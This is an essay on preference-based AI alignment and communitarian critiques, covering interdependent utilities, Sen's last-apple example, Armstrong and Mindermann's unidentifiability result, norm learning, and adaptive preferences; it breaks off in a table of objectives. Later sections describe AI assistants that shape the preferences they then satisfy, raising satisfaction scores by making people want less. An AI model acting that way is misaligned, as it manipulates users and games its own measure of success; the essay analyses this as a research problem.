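A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The mean kappa for whether a paper treats values as individual or collective was 0.028, the lowest of the 15 items for which the team reports agreement. The annotators gave the same answer for 60.8% of papers, but two people who each labeled a random 72% of the papers "individual" and the rest "collective" would agree on about 60%. Kappa for whether values are static or dynamic was 0.133, the fourth lowest, and the annotators gave the same answer less often on that item than on any other.

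Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly every paper gets the same answer, so the team also reports two other statistics. For the individual-or-collective question, these are 0.215 and 0.286, which still indicate weak agreement. In the text, the team describes agreement as high, at around 85% overall, but the 15 rates in the study's table average about 70%.

Part of the trouble probably lies in the questions. The one about individuals and collectives covers both where researchers observe or measure values and where values arise. A pollster who believes that communities form people's values will still interview one person at a time, so an annotator could reasonably put the pollster's work under either heading. On the question about change, a paper counts as static if it says that values don't change or if it doesn't explain how they change, so the 53% can include papers that never mention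 the subject.

Smart and colleagues acknowledge that their survey is not objective and that different readers can interpret the same text differently. The disagreement may also be informative. If careful readers can't tell whether a paper treats values as individual or collective, the paper may not have a settled position.

The better-supported findings are that these papers use preferences as a proxy for values, maximize a score, and seldom specify whose values they mean. These findings don't show that the researchers believe in isolated individuals. A team that collects comparisons from anonymous raters may have no view about how those raters formed their values. In that case, the system it builds depends on the default assumptions in its mathematics.

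Smart and colleagues also make a claim about the mathematics. They argue that anyone who aligns models by optimizing preferences must, at a minimum, believe certain things, including that values are individual and static. Annotating more papers could not establish this, because it is a claim about logic.

### Preferences can be about other people

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the most careful version of this claim. They argue that alignment methods treat a person's preferences as "asocial", meaning independent of other people's preferences and of society's norms. They add that rational choice theory usually treats a preference as a judgment about what would be best for oneself alone, and that alignment research often targets such self-regarding preferences. They grant that the assumption is reasonable for short interactions with few effects on anyone else.

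One of the two works they cite for self-regarding preferences is *Human Compatible* (2019) by Stuart Russell, who helped develop both inverse reinforcement learning and the assistance game. But Russell says nearly the opposite in that book. He proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realize human preferences, and he explains what he means by a preference with a thought experiment in which you watch two films, each showing in full detail a future life you might lead, and say which you prefer. Preferences in this sense "cover everything you might care about, arbitrarily far into the future". He later writes that they certainly extend to the well-being of others, and quotes Adam Smith on how people need others to be happy even when they gain nothing by it.

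The thought experiment is somewhat individualist, because the films show lives that the viewer might lead. Suppose the choir singer wants the choir to survive her. The two films of her life could be identical even if the choir folded the spring after her death in one future and flourished in the other. Russell's phrase about the far future suggests that he would still count her wish. If so, the definition covers whole futures of the world, and the films illustrate it only loosely.

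The other paper they cite introduced the assistance game, and its definition of the game doesn't restrict preferences to the self either. The reward depends on the state of the world, which includes other people. A designer could choose a θ under which the singer cares only about whether her neighbors sleep well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example about paperclips and staples involves nobody else's welfare, but the definition doesn't require that.

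So the charge fails if it means that the mathematics can represent only selfish people. Researchers can still collect selfish preferences, though, if they ask people only what they want for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a developer who asks users whether they would personally enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted stories, and most say yes. The same users might answer differently if asked what such a model should do, all things considered, because they would then think about the writers. Both answers are preferences, and a reward model can fit either equally well.

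Li (2026) makes a slightly different version of this objection in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, arguing that preferences often focus on the individual, whereas an AI in a hospital may have to follow the ethics of a profession. Nurses may learn to stress holistic care and speaking up for the patient, while physicians stress diagnosis and treatment, and a developer who pools the two groups could lose this difference. The warning is sound, but the problem is the pooling, because a nurse's own preferences about how to treat a patient can reflect her training perfectly well.

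### Caring as a number

Economists have long modeled concern for others by letting one person's utility depend on another's, and philosophers and computer scientists call the result interdependent preferences. Suppose the singer has a brother, and each cares about how well things go for the other. Let x₁ be her well-being leaving him aside, x₂ his leaving her aside, and a the weight that each gives to the other's overall utility:

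U₁ = x₁ + aU₂

U₂ = x₂ + aU₁

Each utility appears in the definition of the other. That looks circular, but substituting the second line into the first gives U₁ = x₁ + ax₂ + a²U₁, and collecting the terms in U₁ gives

U₁ = (x₁ + ax₂) / (1 − a²)

With a = 0.5, this is U₁ = (x₁ + 0.5x₂) / 0.75. Suppose the singer's assistant can fill a free Saturday with either an outing for her, worth 2 units to her, or child care for her brother, worth 5 units to him. The outing would raise her utility by 2/0.75 = 2.67, and the child care would raise it by 2.5/0.75 = 3.33. An assistant that serves only the singer should therefore help her brother. It should do so whenever a is between 0.4 and 1, because 5a is then more than 2.

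The division by 0.75 comes from feedback between their utilities. She is glad when he does well, he is glad that she is glad, and so on, with each round weaker than the one before. If a were 1, the rounds would never weaken and the equations would give no sensible answer. The two weights can differ. If she gives his utility the weight a and he gives hers the weight b, the divisor is 1 − ab. A parent can weigh a child's utility at 2, twice as heavily as her own well-being, as long as the child weighs her utility at less than a half.

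Russell uses a simpler version without the echo, in which Alice's overall utility is her own intrinsic well-being plus a "caring factor" times Bob's intrinsic well-being, and Bob's utility has the same form. For the singer's Saturday, this gives 2 against 2.5, so the assistant makes the same choice.

When a machine serves two people and maximizes the sum of their utilities, it can favor the one who cares less about the other. Suppose that Alice doesn't care about Bob at all and that Bob has a caring factor of 0.5 toward Alice. A unit of well-being for Alice then adds 1 to her utility and 0.5 to his, for a total of 1.5, while a unit for Bob adds only 1. If the machine can give Alice 5 units or Bob 6, it gives them to Alice, because the totals are 7.5 and 6. Russell acknowledges that this may seem grossly unfair to readers, but answers that Bob would be content with the outcome in this model,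 and that a Bob who resented it would need an extra term for resentment. He suggests that readers who find this unrealistic imagine that Alice is Bob's newborn daughter. The reply works for a newborn, but it is much less convincing for two colleagues, one of whom has learned that the machine helps him less because he is kind.

Caring factors can also be negative. The economist Jeffrey Sachs once told Russell about a farmer in Bangladesh who lost his house, fields, animals and one of his children in a flood. The farmer said he was pretty happy, because his neighbor had lost a wife and all his children. Russell, following the economist John Harsanyi, holds that machines should ignore purely malicious preferences. He is less sure about envy and pride, which are far more common and may be mixed with self-respect.

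Envy is also hard to separate from a lack of affection. Say that Bob has a caring factor of 0.8 toward Alice, but that he also loses 0.2 for every unit by which she is better off than he is, and gains 0.2 for every unit by which she is worse off. His utility is then

x_B + 0.8x_A − 0.2(x_A − x_B) = 1.2x_B + 0.6x_A = 1.2(x_B + 0.5x_A)

This envious Bob, whose caring factor is 0.8, will make the same choices as a Bob without envy whose caring factor is 0.5. Offered 2 units for himself or 3 for Alice, both would keep the 2. If the machine set envy aside, it would find that the first Bob prefers Alice to have the 3, since 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, while the second still prefers to keep the 2, since 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A designer who wants the machine to respect Bob's affection and disregard his envy would therefore need to know which Bob it is dealing with, and his choices can't show this. Even if Bob explained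 his motives perfectly, the designer would face the same decision as with the singer's spite.

### Is the mathematics neutral?

Russell generally answers critics by saying that the method does not prescribe what people should want. *Human-Compatible AI*, by Gardels, the editor of the magazine *Noema*, includes an exchange about this. Gardels had argued that no single set of human values exists for machines to adopt, and Russell replied that nobody he knows in the field thinks otherwise. He said that a machine that maximized the sum of everyone's utilities would already take this variety into account. If its action affected only Chinese people, its choice would reflect "their (supposed) communitarian values", and if it affected only Americans, it would reflect their supposed individualism. If an action affected both, the machine would have to make trade-offs, as the United Nations or God would.

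Others in the field have made the same defense. Smart and colleagues quote a 2018 paper by Leike and colleagues, who describe their approach to reward modeling as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm, the user's preferences, and the legal or social framework". The approach needs only enough feedback. Russell writes in a short paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, that machines should respond to human values and needs "whatever they are".

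The defense succeeds against the accusation that the method favors individualists. If the singer wants above all to be a loyal member of her choir, a machine can learn that and help her be one. Russell doesn't hold an individualist psychology himself. He reports the view of social identity theorists that people's self-esteem depends on belonging to groups and on how those groups compare with others. He concludes that human behavior is hard to understand without knowing which groups people think they belong to.

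But Russell sometimes departs from neutrality. He is willing to ignore malice, which he calls putting "a (cautious) thumb on the scales of justice". At the end of his exchange with Gardels, he also says that if someone's deeply held religious belief requires killing you, your right to life always wins. A sum of utilities doesn't guarantee that. If a death gave 1,000 believers 1 unit each and took 900 from the victim, the killing would increase the total. Russell is surely right to forbid it, but the prohibition is a moral judgment he adds to the sum.

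The method also takes a position on why people's values count. In a village where everyone agrees that the elders should settle disputes over land, a machine that maximizes the villagers' utilities will support the elders. But it counts their authority only as something villagers want, so if half of the villagers change their minds, it will give the elders' decisions correspondingly less weight. The elders may object that their authority never depended on how many people liked it. Most liberals would approve of the machine's approach, but someone who accepts the communitarian claim about authority would not, and she could fairly deny that the method is neutral between her and the liberals.

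### If the attachment is part of the person

The singer's equations start with her own well-being x₁ and then add a weight *a* for her brother. A designer can change this weight, and the equations still describe "person 1". Sandel, by contrast, holds that some attachments partly make people who they are. On his view, a woman who had never cared about her brother would not simply be the singer with a different weight.

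Russell divides preferences into those about one's own intrinsic well-being, such as shelter, warmth and safety, and those about the well-being of others. In a parenthesis, he notes considerable dispute about whether the two can be separated neatly, but he puts it aside.

The designer of a machine that serves one person whose attachments are settled doesn't need to decide whether Sandel is right about the self. If a mother's assistant can do either 2 units of good for her or 5 for her baby, and she would choose the baby, the assistant should too, whether her love is a very strong preference or part of her identity. The deeper attachment may well show up as a larger weight, a, on the baby's good, or as a refusal to accept any amount of comfort for herself in exchange for harm to the child. A designer could represent that refusal by dropping the assumption that she can rank every pair of outcomes,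 which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think designers should often do anyway.

His claim starts to matter when a machine serves several people. Bob lost out to Alice because the machine counted her well-being twice, once in her preferences and once in his. An obvious fix is to add up only what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call welfare preferences, which are preferences about one's own welfare that exclude concern for other people's. The machine would then compare 5 units for Alice with 6 for Bob and decide in Bob's favor.

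This repair needs the separation that Russell put aside. That separation is easy enough to imagine for two colleagues, but for the mother it is not clear what the machine should measure. Someone could list her sleep, meals and health, but how her life is going, as she would tell it, depends a great deal on how the baby is doing. If Sandel is right about her, a complete account of her welfare must include the baby. The designer must then either count the baby twice or use a measure of the mother's welfare that she would not recognize as hers.

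The claim also matters when the machine can affect the attachment. Suppose the singer's own well-being is 2 and her brother is in serious trouble, at −6. With a = 0.5 in Russell's version, her utility is 2 − 3 = −1. If she stopped caring about him, it would be 2. If the machine scored only her final utility, making her stop caring would count as a gain of 3, although her brother would be no better off. Scored with her present weight, the change gains nothing. Sandel's view gives a reason to use the present weight, because the woman who no longer cared would not quite be the person the machine set out to help. The standard assistance game avoids the problem only by keeping θ fixed, and Russell lists changing preferences among the unsolved questions for his approach.

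### Why modeling concern is only a partial solution

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues know that preferences can include concern for others. They recommend modeling this concern, for example with recursive utility functions like the singer's, or with rewards that depend on social norms as well as other people's welfare. But they regard such models as an intermediate step, for reasons that have little to do with selfishness.

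They distinguish two ways in which other people influence what someone wants. Sometimes the influence is instrumental, as when a person follows a norm because it is convenient. At other times it is constitutive, as in a parent's concern for a child or a feminist's desire to uphold a norm of equality. They claim that other people's interests or a shared norm sometimes form part of what someone wants, but leave open whether these form part of who she is, so their claim is weaker than Sandel's.

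The distinction matters in practice, but a caring factor can hide it. Suppose the wife whose tradition expects her to obey her husband consistently gives up 2 units of her own for 3 of his, and a machine fits a weight of 0.9 to her behavior. She may love him that much, or she may care about him very little and give way because refusing would bring her a week of reproaches from both families. In the second case, an assistant that could save money for her without anyone finding out ought to do so, but if it relies on the fitted weight, it will spend the money on him.

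A better model could include her aversion to the reproaches, and the machine might then estimate her affection correctly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a further worry that this would not resolve. Even if she has accepted the norm and sincerely wants to put him first, the norm may be oppressive, and her preferences may run against her own interests. An interdependent utility function can represent how much weight she gives him, but not whether she should give him that much. They conclude that these models still risk treating preferences as the foundation, when the values and norms that produce them are more basic.

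Their last reason is that a person under social influence has several sets of preferences. The wife has those she would hold if she considered only her own welfare, those that include her affection for her husband, and those she acts on while both families are watching. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that deciding which set the machine should serve requires normative considerations that the preferences themselves don't supply. They look for these in standards for what a good assistant does, though this proposal has its own difficulties.

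The machine could describe the sets to the wife and ask her to choose among them. That would often be the right thing to do, and it fits the spirit of the assistance game. But her answer is also behavior, given under the same norms as the rest. To interpret it, the machine would need information about what a wife in her community is allowed to say about her husband, and what people would take her to mean by it.

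## Can a person's values be inferred from choices without knowing the norms behind them?

If the communitarian claim about meaning is right, the obedient wife's case is typical, and a machine must understand a good deal about a person's society before it can infer their values from their choices.

### Acts that exist only through shared meanings

A camera can record a singer raising her hand at her choir's annual meeting, but the movement alone doesn't make it a vote. Taylor argued in *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971) that voting exists only where people draw certain distinctions. They must treat many small choices as adding up to a decision, by a majority or some other rule, and they must distinguish a valid vote from an invalid one and a real choice from a forced one.

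Taylor was extending an idea from the philosopher John Searle. Some rules, such as the rule against theft, regulate things that people could do anyway. Others, which Searle called constitutive, create the activity they govern. Without the rules for the queen, people could still push a piece of wood around a board, but they wouldn't be playing chess. Taylor thought the same is true of practices without definite rules. In a negotiation, some remarks count as making a new offer and others as walking out because the people involved share a practice that gives the remarks those meanings.

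Taylor's main example is the traditional Japanese village, which, according to historians, highly valued unanimous decisions. Villagers discussed their differences and adjusted to one another, but two parties openly pressing for the best terms would have broken the consensus. Taylor concludes that the villagers were not bargaining in the modern Western sense. An observer might still classify their discussions as bargaining and use a statistical model to infer the lowest offer each villager would accept. The model would probably produce a number even for a villager who had never thought of the matter as an exchange of offers.

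Taylor criticized the political science of his day for treating observable acts and individuals' attitudes, the latter usually recorded with questionnaires, as "brute data", his term for data that nobody can challenge by offering another interpretation. He thought this left out the meanings that people share because they take part in the same practices. These are different from beliefs that most people happen to hold. For example, Taylor suggests that the dispute between the two sides in the American Civil War was so bitter partly because each side fully understood the other.

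The assistance game similarly separates observable facts, which are its states and actions, from the person's attitudes, which θ represents. The shared meanings enter earlier, when the designer decides what to list as a state or an action. A designer who includes "vote for the new conductor" among the singer's actions has already drawn on what people know about choirs and elections.

A machine can still count votes. Taylor grants in a footnote that an observer can verify as brute data that someone voted Liberal, because the institution already supplies the categories. His argument is about where those categories come from, and it does not settle whether a machine could learn them.

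### The last apple

The economist Amartya Sen raised a related problem in "Rational Fools" (1977), using a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large one. When the first complains, the second asks which apple he would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that the first has nothing to complain about, since he got the small one.

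Sen explains this by distinguishing sympathy from commitment. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he enjoys his friend's pleasure, he has lost nothing. His anger suggests he would have taken it out of commitment to a rule of good manners, which he expected his friend to follow too. The caring factor of the previous section can represent sympathy. Commitment is harder to represent, because a committed person may knowingly choose what is worse for her.

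Economists had tests of whether a person's choices are consistent. One of the weakest requires that someone who takes x and rejects y from a short menu not take y and reject x when more options are added. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can apply such tests without "something external to choice behavior (such as objectives, values, or norms)".

Bossert and Suzumura (2008) quote a well-known example from Amartya Sen in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*. A dinner guest can take the last apple in the basket or nothing, and she politely takes nothing. Had there been two apples, she would have taken one. These choices fail the standard test of consistency, although there is nothing odd about them.

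The noisy-choice model handles her badly. Let an apple have reward r and nothing have reward 0, set β to 1, and suppose the machine sees her with each basket equally often. According to the model, the chances that she does what she in fact always does are

P(nothing, from one apple) = 1 / (1 + eʳ)

P(an apple, from two apples) = 2eʳ / (1 + 2eʳ)

The product of these is largest when eʳ = 1/√2 = 0.71, so the best-fitting r is −0.35. By this estimate, she mildly dislikes apples, and each of her perfectly regular choices had a probability of only 59%. An assistant relying on it would leave apples off her shopping list.

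The problem comes from the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a property that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention. In the noisy-choice model, the odds of taking a particular apple over taking nothing are eʳ, whatever else is in the basket. The guest's odds are zero when the basket holds one apple and very high when it holds two, so no value of r fits both. Another year of observing her would only narrow the machine's estimate around −0.35.

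The estimate also depends on how many apples her hosts put out. If nine baskets in ten held two apples, the best fit would be r = 1.59, which would imply that she likes apples a good deal. But it would also imply that she takes the last apple 83% of the time, which she never does.

### What the repair costs

A designer can fix the model by adding a feature for "last one left" with a penalty c, so that the last apple is worth r − c. With r = 3 and c = 6, the model predicts a 95% chance that she leaves the last apple and a 98% chance that she takes an apple when there are two. The positive value of r also correctly indicates that she likes apples.

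Bossert and Suzumura give a general version of this repair. They represent a norm as a list of pairs, each consisting of a menu and an option the norm forbids choosing from it. A person counts as rational if she picks the best option the norm permits. The list can represent any norm that leaves at least one permitted option on every menu, but it has to come from outside the theory.

In *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (2009), Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu object that people sometimes break norms. Someone who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years may take the last mango at a party, although he would leave the last pear. Modelling the norm as a penalty fits his choices better than modelling it as a prohibition, because a strong enough liking can outweigh a penalty.

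To infer a person's values from her choices, someone has to know which features of the situation matter. A guest who politely leaves the last apple on her hostess's tray may finish the apples in her own kitchen, where being the last one left doesn't matter. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also imagine a hostess who mentions that she bought the pears but grew the apples herself. Good manners might then rule out taking a pear, even though the tray holds the same fruit.

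A designer who doesn't know the norms could have the machine treat every situation as different, so that an apple from a basket of one and an apple from a basket of two are separate options with separate rewards. Bhattacharyya and colleagues show that it is then logically impossible to fail the consistency tests. Any behavior will fit some reward function, so the machine can't use that function to predict what the person would choose from a basket of three. To generalize from one situation to another, it needs information about which differences between them matter to the person. Bhattacharyya and colleagues accept that redescribing the options removes the inconsistency, but they think Sen's basic point survives because one still has to ask about the person's motives.

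A large network trained on thousands of dinners would soon learn that the number of apples in the basket predicts what guests do, so nobody needs to write down the norm in advance. But a feature that predicts behavior can still have several interpretations. A penalty on taking the last apple fits both a polite guest and one who suspects that it is bruised. When the host says "please, finish them", only the polite guest will be pleased.

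In another of Sen's examples, which Bossert and Suzumura also discuss, adding an option reverses a choice between two others, as it did with the apples. Someone would accept a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but she stays home when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. She does so because the offer of cocaine has changed her opinion of the host, not out of politeness. A machine could distinguish this case from the apples with more data or with some knowledge of what people think of cocaine.

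### Would complete evidence be enough?

More observations will often help, as they would with the bruised apple. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what would happen if the machine had all the behavioral evidence it could ever get. They assume that it already knows what a person would do in every situation, which they call her policy, π. It still has to work out two things: her reward function, R, and her planner, p, which is whatever process turns her rewards into actions, including all her biases and mistakes. A pair fits the evidence if

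p(R) = π

They prove that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner makes this equation true. The proof takes one line, since one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward and produces π. The ambiguity that Ng and Russell found concerned people who choose well, and an observer can remove part of it by watching such people in enough different environments, but watching longer cannot remove the ambiguity here.

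Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest theory that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and find that some absurd pairs are very short. Applied to the dinner guest, three of them are:

- She wants nothing at all, and her planner simply produces her behavior.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and she always succeeds.
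- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does at each moment, and she always fails.

Each of these accounts takes little more than a description of her behavior. The sensible account, in which she likes apples, cares about manners and sometimes makes mistakes, is longer because it must also specify which of her choices are mistakes and how bad they are. Another account of about the same length as the sensible one reverses the sign of every reward and has the planner pick the worst option instead of the best. In that account, she hates apples and good manners and always acts against her own wishes.

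Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd pairs are among the simplest, given a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They argue, but do not prove, that sensible pairs are more complex. One reason they give is anchoring bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A complete account of a person would need to specify the size of this effect, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

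People nevertheless interpret one another all the time, and their interpretations often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behavior. They call these normative assumptions and say that people don't learn them from observation.

Taylor had reached a similar conclusion about interpretation in general. Someone who defends one reading of an act can only appeal to readings of other acts, and the argument ends in either a shared understanding or deadlock. But the theorem gives communitarians less support than this resemblance suggests. It isn't about norms or communities, and it applies to both a hermit and a dinner guest. If evolution gave everyone the same normative assumptions, the theorem would still hold, but the assumptions wouldn't come from any particular tradition.

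Some of the background needed to infer a person's values from their choices does seem to vary between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, which the study attributed to different cultural conceptions of the person. So the communitarian claim is probably true of some of this background, but nobody knows how much.

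Armstrong and Mindermann write that the result is no reason for despair, and hope that a few modest assumptions will allow a machine to infer the rest from enough data. Noisy choice is one such assumption. It rules out the possibility that the guest always acts against her own wishes, but it still gives the wrong answer about the last apple.

### Learning norms by watching

A machine could also try to infer the norms. *Alignment is social*, the abstract of a talk at a machine-learning conference, observes that human societies get people to behave acceptably through shared classifications of conduct, without giving everyone the same preferences. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes artificial agents that try to work out such classifications. Each agent assumes that the others may be following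 shared norms while pursuing their own interests. When the others keep passing up something they would be expected to want, the agent takes this as evidence of a norm.

Suppose a newcomer at the dinner table thinks there is a 10% chance of a norm against taking the last apple, and assumes that for any guest an apple has a value of 1 and breaking the norm has a value of −3. Under the noisy-choice formula, a guest leaves the last apple 27% of the time if there is no norm and 88% of the time if there is one. After three different guests have left it, the newcomer should put the probability of the norm at about 80%. The probability rises quickly because each guest's choice is evidence about the same norm.

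The conclusion assumes that guests like apples. If the newcomer thought the guests were full after dinner and valued an apple at −1, the same three observations would raise the probability only to 21%. It would learn more by also watching baskets with two apples, since full guests would leave those too. So a machine can in principle infer desires and norms together, if it considers the right candidates for both and sees enough different situations.

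Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested the method in a simulated world where agents collect apples. The apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and more slowly as a river becomes polluted. Three experienced agents followed five norms. One required agents in the cleaner role to clean the river once it was more than 30% polluted, and another required farmers to pay the cleaners in apples. A newcomer watched for 300 steps and estimated how likely each of 68 possible norms was, starting with a low probability for each. The researchers ran every version of the experiment 13 times.

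Within those 300 steps, the newcomer became confident of 83% of the norms in force, on average, whereas earlier methods that learn by trial and error had needed millions of steps. But only 32% of the norms it became confident of were in force. That share was 6% when the experienced agents followed a single norm.

The newcomer sometimes wrongly concluded that agents must not move when the river was more than 55% polluted. The cleaners worked so regularly that the river never got that dirty, so nobody ever broke the supposed rule. The newcomer also gave the farmers' real duty to pay the cleaners an average probability of only 40%. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed, which the newcomer took as a sign that the duty didn't exist. In other cases, it accepted near-duplicates of real norms with slightly different pollution thresholds. It judged each candidate separately,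 so evidence for the real norm didn't count against similar ones.

In another experiment, three agents began with no norms and tried out possible ones while watching one another. They converged on a shared set, but many of these norms served no purpose. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan think this happened because they had designed the agents to dislike breaking any norm they believed in.

These experiments do not solve the guest's problem, because the newcomer's model of the others already included what they wanted, so it had to infer only the norms. Inverse reinforcement learning usually infers what people want but assumes that no norms constrain their choices. A real assistant would have to infer both, and there would be far more than 68 possible norms.

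The designers also gave the newcomer its vocabulary, including "cleaner", "territory" and "pay". An observer without these words might notice that apples change hands after someone cleans the river, but mistake them for a gift. That would matter on a day when the farmer had no apples, because the farmer would owe the cleaner only if the apples were payment. Taylor's argument applies to this difference, and the experiment doesn't test it.

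### Do language models already have the background?

Language models may be the most promising source of this vocabulary. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest using one to supply the starting probabilities for different norms, to judge whether an action complies with a norm written in plain English, or to translate legal documents into formal rules. They didn't try any of these uses in their experiments.

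In 1971, Taylor described computer models of intelligence as an attempt to avoid interpretation by applying explicit procedures to input that a machine could recognize. That description does not fit a system trained on what people write. People who vote, bargain and go to dinner parties constantly interpret one another in their writing. They say that a guest was being polite, or that someone stayed home out of spite. A model trained on enough of this text can be expected to suggest politeness when someone asks why a guest left the last apple, and it is unlikely to suggest that she secretly hates apples.

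This doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because writing is behavior too, and a designer who uses the model's explanations is assuming that people mostly describe one another's motives correctly. That assumption seems reasonable, and relying on it is much easier than listing every norm by hand. This approach also partly supports the communitarian view, since the machine's interpretation of the guest would depend on a language that her community shares.

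But text is an uneven record of norms. People seldom write down what everyone around them knows, and they may write more about breaches of a norm than about the many times people follow it. Some societies also publish far more than others. A model trained mostly on text from places where people bargain might well describe the Japanese villagers as negotiating, and most of its users would find that description natural.

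Knowing that a norm exists is also easier than knowing whether it applies in a particular family. Leaving the last apple is polite in some families, but in others it suggests that the fruit was bad. A good test of whether a model can tell these families apart would describe the same act in several communities and check whether the model's interpretation changes as the members' interpretations do. A quiz on etiquette would not show whether the model can make this distinction.

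A model that passed this test would still have learned only what such an act usually means in each community. The guest may think the rule about the last apple is absurd and follow it only when her mother is at the table. Her assistant should start with the usual interpretation, but it must give her own words and choices enough weight to override it, or it will serve a typical member of her community instead of her.

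## What should an AI serve when it helps to form people's values?

An assistant that gives plenty of weight to a person's words and choices can still go wrong if it has helped to shape them. The communitarian claim about origin, that society forms people's preferences, has a weak and a strong form, and only the strong form is a serious problem for the assistance game.

The weak form of the claim is that people's preferences have social causes. The singer may love Brahms because her grandmother sang in the same choir. This is compatible with the standard game, since θ represents what she values, not how she came to value it. Her assistant can get her to rehearsals on time without knowing about the grandmother. Russell accepts much of the weak claim. He has suggested that children acquire preferences partly by something like inverse reinforcement learning, adopting whatever preferences would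 explain the behavior of the people around them. A social cause doesn't make a preference count for less, since everything she wants has a cause, including her taste for sugar.

Preferences also change with age and circumstance. If the assistant doesn't influence those changes, it only has to keep up with them.

According to the strong form, people's preferences are still forming, and the AI helps to form them. Suppose the singer's calendar assistant detects that she is tired on Thursdays, starts declining rehearsals for her and offers her a streamed concert instead. By spring she streams most weeks, and the assistant infers that she prefers streaming. That may well be correct, but the assistant helped to produce the preference it now satisfies, so her satisfaction is weak evidence that it has served her well.

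Whether this leaves the assistant without any independent target depends on how much of her it has influenced. If it has changed only how she spends Thursdays, the change can still be judged by the rest of her values. But if a child has talked to an AI tutor every day since the age of four, nobody could say what she would have valued without the tutor, just as nobody can say what she would have been like without her native language.

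### Wants that shrink to fit

Philosophers and economists worried about the origin of preferences long before AI. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In Elster's sense, a preference is adaptive if a person's wants have shrunk to fit what she can get, without her choosing or noticing it. He contrasted this with deliberate character planning, as when a singer whose voice is failing teaches herself to love listening. The fox and the singer both end up content with what they have and differ only in how they got there, so even a complete record of their present preferences would not show the difference.

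Elster used the fable of the fox and the grapes to argue against utilitarians. If people stop wanting what they can't have, withholding it from them doesn't reduce the sum of satisfied wants.

Sen was more concerned with poverty. He argued that people who have long been deprived or dominated may learn to take pleasure in small mercies and cut their desires down to what seems realistic. He cited a health survey in Bengal in 1944, the year after a great famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, but only about one in forty widows did, although widows were a badly deprived group. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in a dry region of southern India without a reliable supply of clean water. They apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government program encouraged them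 to see it differently.

These cases are hard for preference-based AI to handle because nothing in the behavior reveals them. The widows' answers might be sincere, consistent and steady, and an assistant that asked about their health would conclude that they needed no help. Worse, an AI scored on how satisfied people are can raise its score either by giving them more or by getting them to want less.

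Describing people's preferences as adaptive can also be wrong and insulting. Many people who become disabled report that their lives go well, and outsiders who attribute this to adaptation may be mistaken about disability. Adjusting one's wants is not always a defect either, since most people who once hoped to be astronauts are better off for having dropped the idea. To criticize a preference as adaptive, one needs a view about which circumstances people should not have to adjust to. Nussbaum supplies a list of central capabilities, things that everyone should be able to do or be, such as having good health and taking part in politics. Sen shares the general approach but leaves the choice of capabilities to public discussion instead of fixing a list. In both cases, the standard comes from outside the preferences being judged.

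If a preference is suspect because someone shaped a person to fit her circumstances, it is also suspect when her community did the shaping. Communitarians therefore can't use this objection only against AI designers.

### One singer, two sets of values

Suppose the singer's assistant has to score her options as it plans two periods. At the start, she values a choir evening at 3 and an evening of solo streaming at 2. A period of streaming changes these values to 1 and 5. Only streaming changes her values, and the change lasts.

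| Plan | By her initial values | By her values at each moment | By her final values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choir twice | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Streaming twice | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 5 + 5 = 10 |

The choir is best by her initial values, streaming is best by the other two measures, and a mixture of the two is never best. The table alone can't determine what the assistant should do, because the ranking depends on which version of her it serves.

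The second and third columns also rest on an unstated assumption that a 5 from the later singer means as much as a 5 from the earlier one. The theorem that turns preferences into numbers doesn't guarantee this. Halving both of her later values, to 0.5 and 2.5, would leave the preferences they describe unchanged. Streaming twice would then score 4.5 by her values at each moment and 5 by her final values, and the choir would win in every column. But rescaling can't remove the disagreement. The earlier singer prefers choir twice to streaming twice, by 6 to 4, and the later singer prefers streaming twice to choir twice, by 10 to 2.

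### Eight objectives and their flaws

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a general form. Russell is one of the co-authors. They start from the usual model of an agent acting in a changing world and let the person change along with it:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that the next state of the world is s′ and the person's next state of mind is θ′, given the present s and θ and the machine's action a. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, which can score any action, including those the machine takes when the person is in a different state of mind. A model can therefore represent someone who now dreads being happily manipulated later. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single plan is best according to every θ that the person could reach, as in the singer's case.

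Any claim that a machine influences someone needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues compare how the person's values change with how they would have changed if the machine had done nothing.

They then examine eight objectives, each a different rule for deciding whose evaluation counts. The table applies them to the singer, on the assumption that she would go to the choir if the assistant left her alone.

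| Objective | What scores a plan | Plan for the singer | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Her values at each moment | Streaming twice | It pays to change her if her new values are easier to satisfy |
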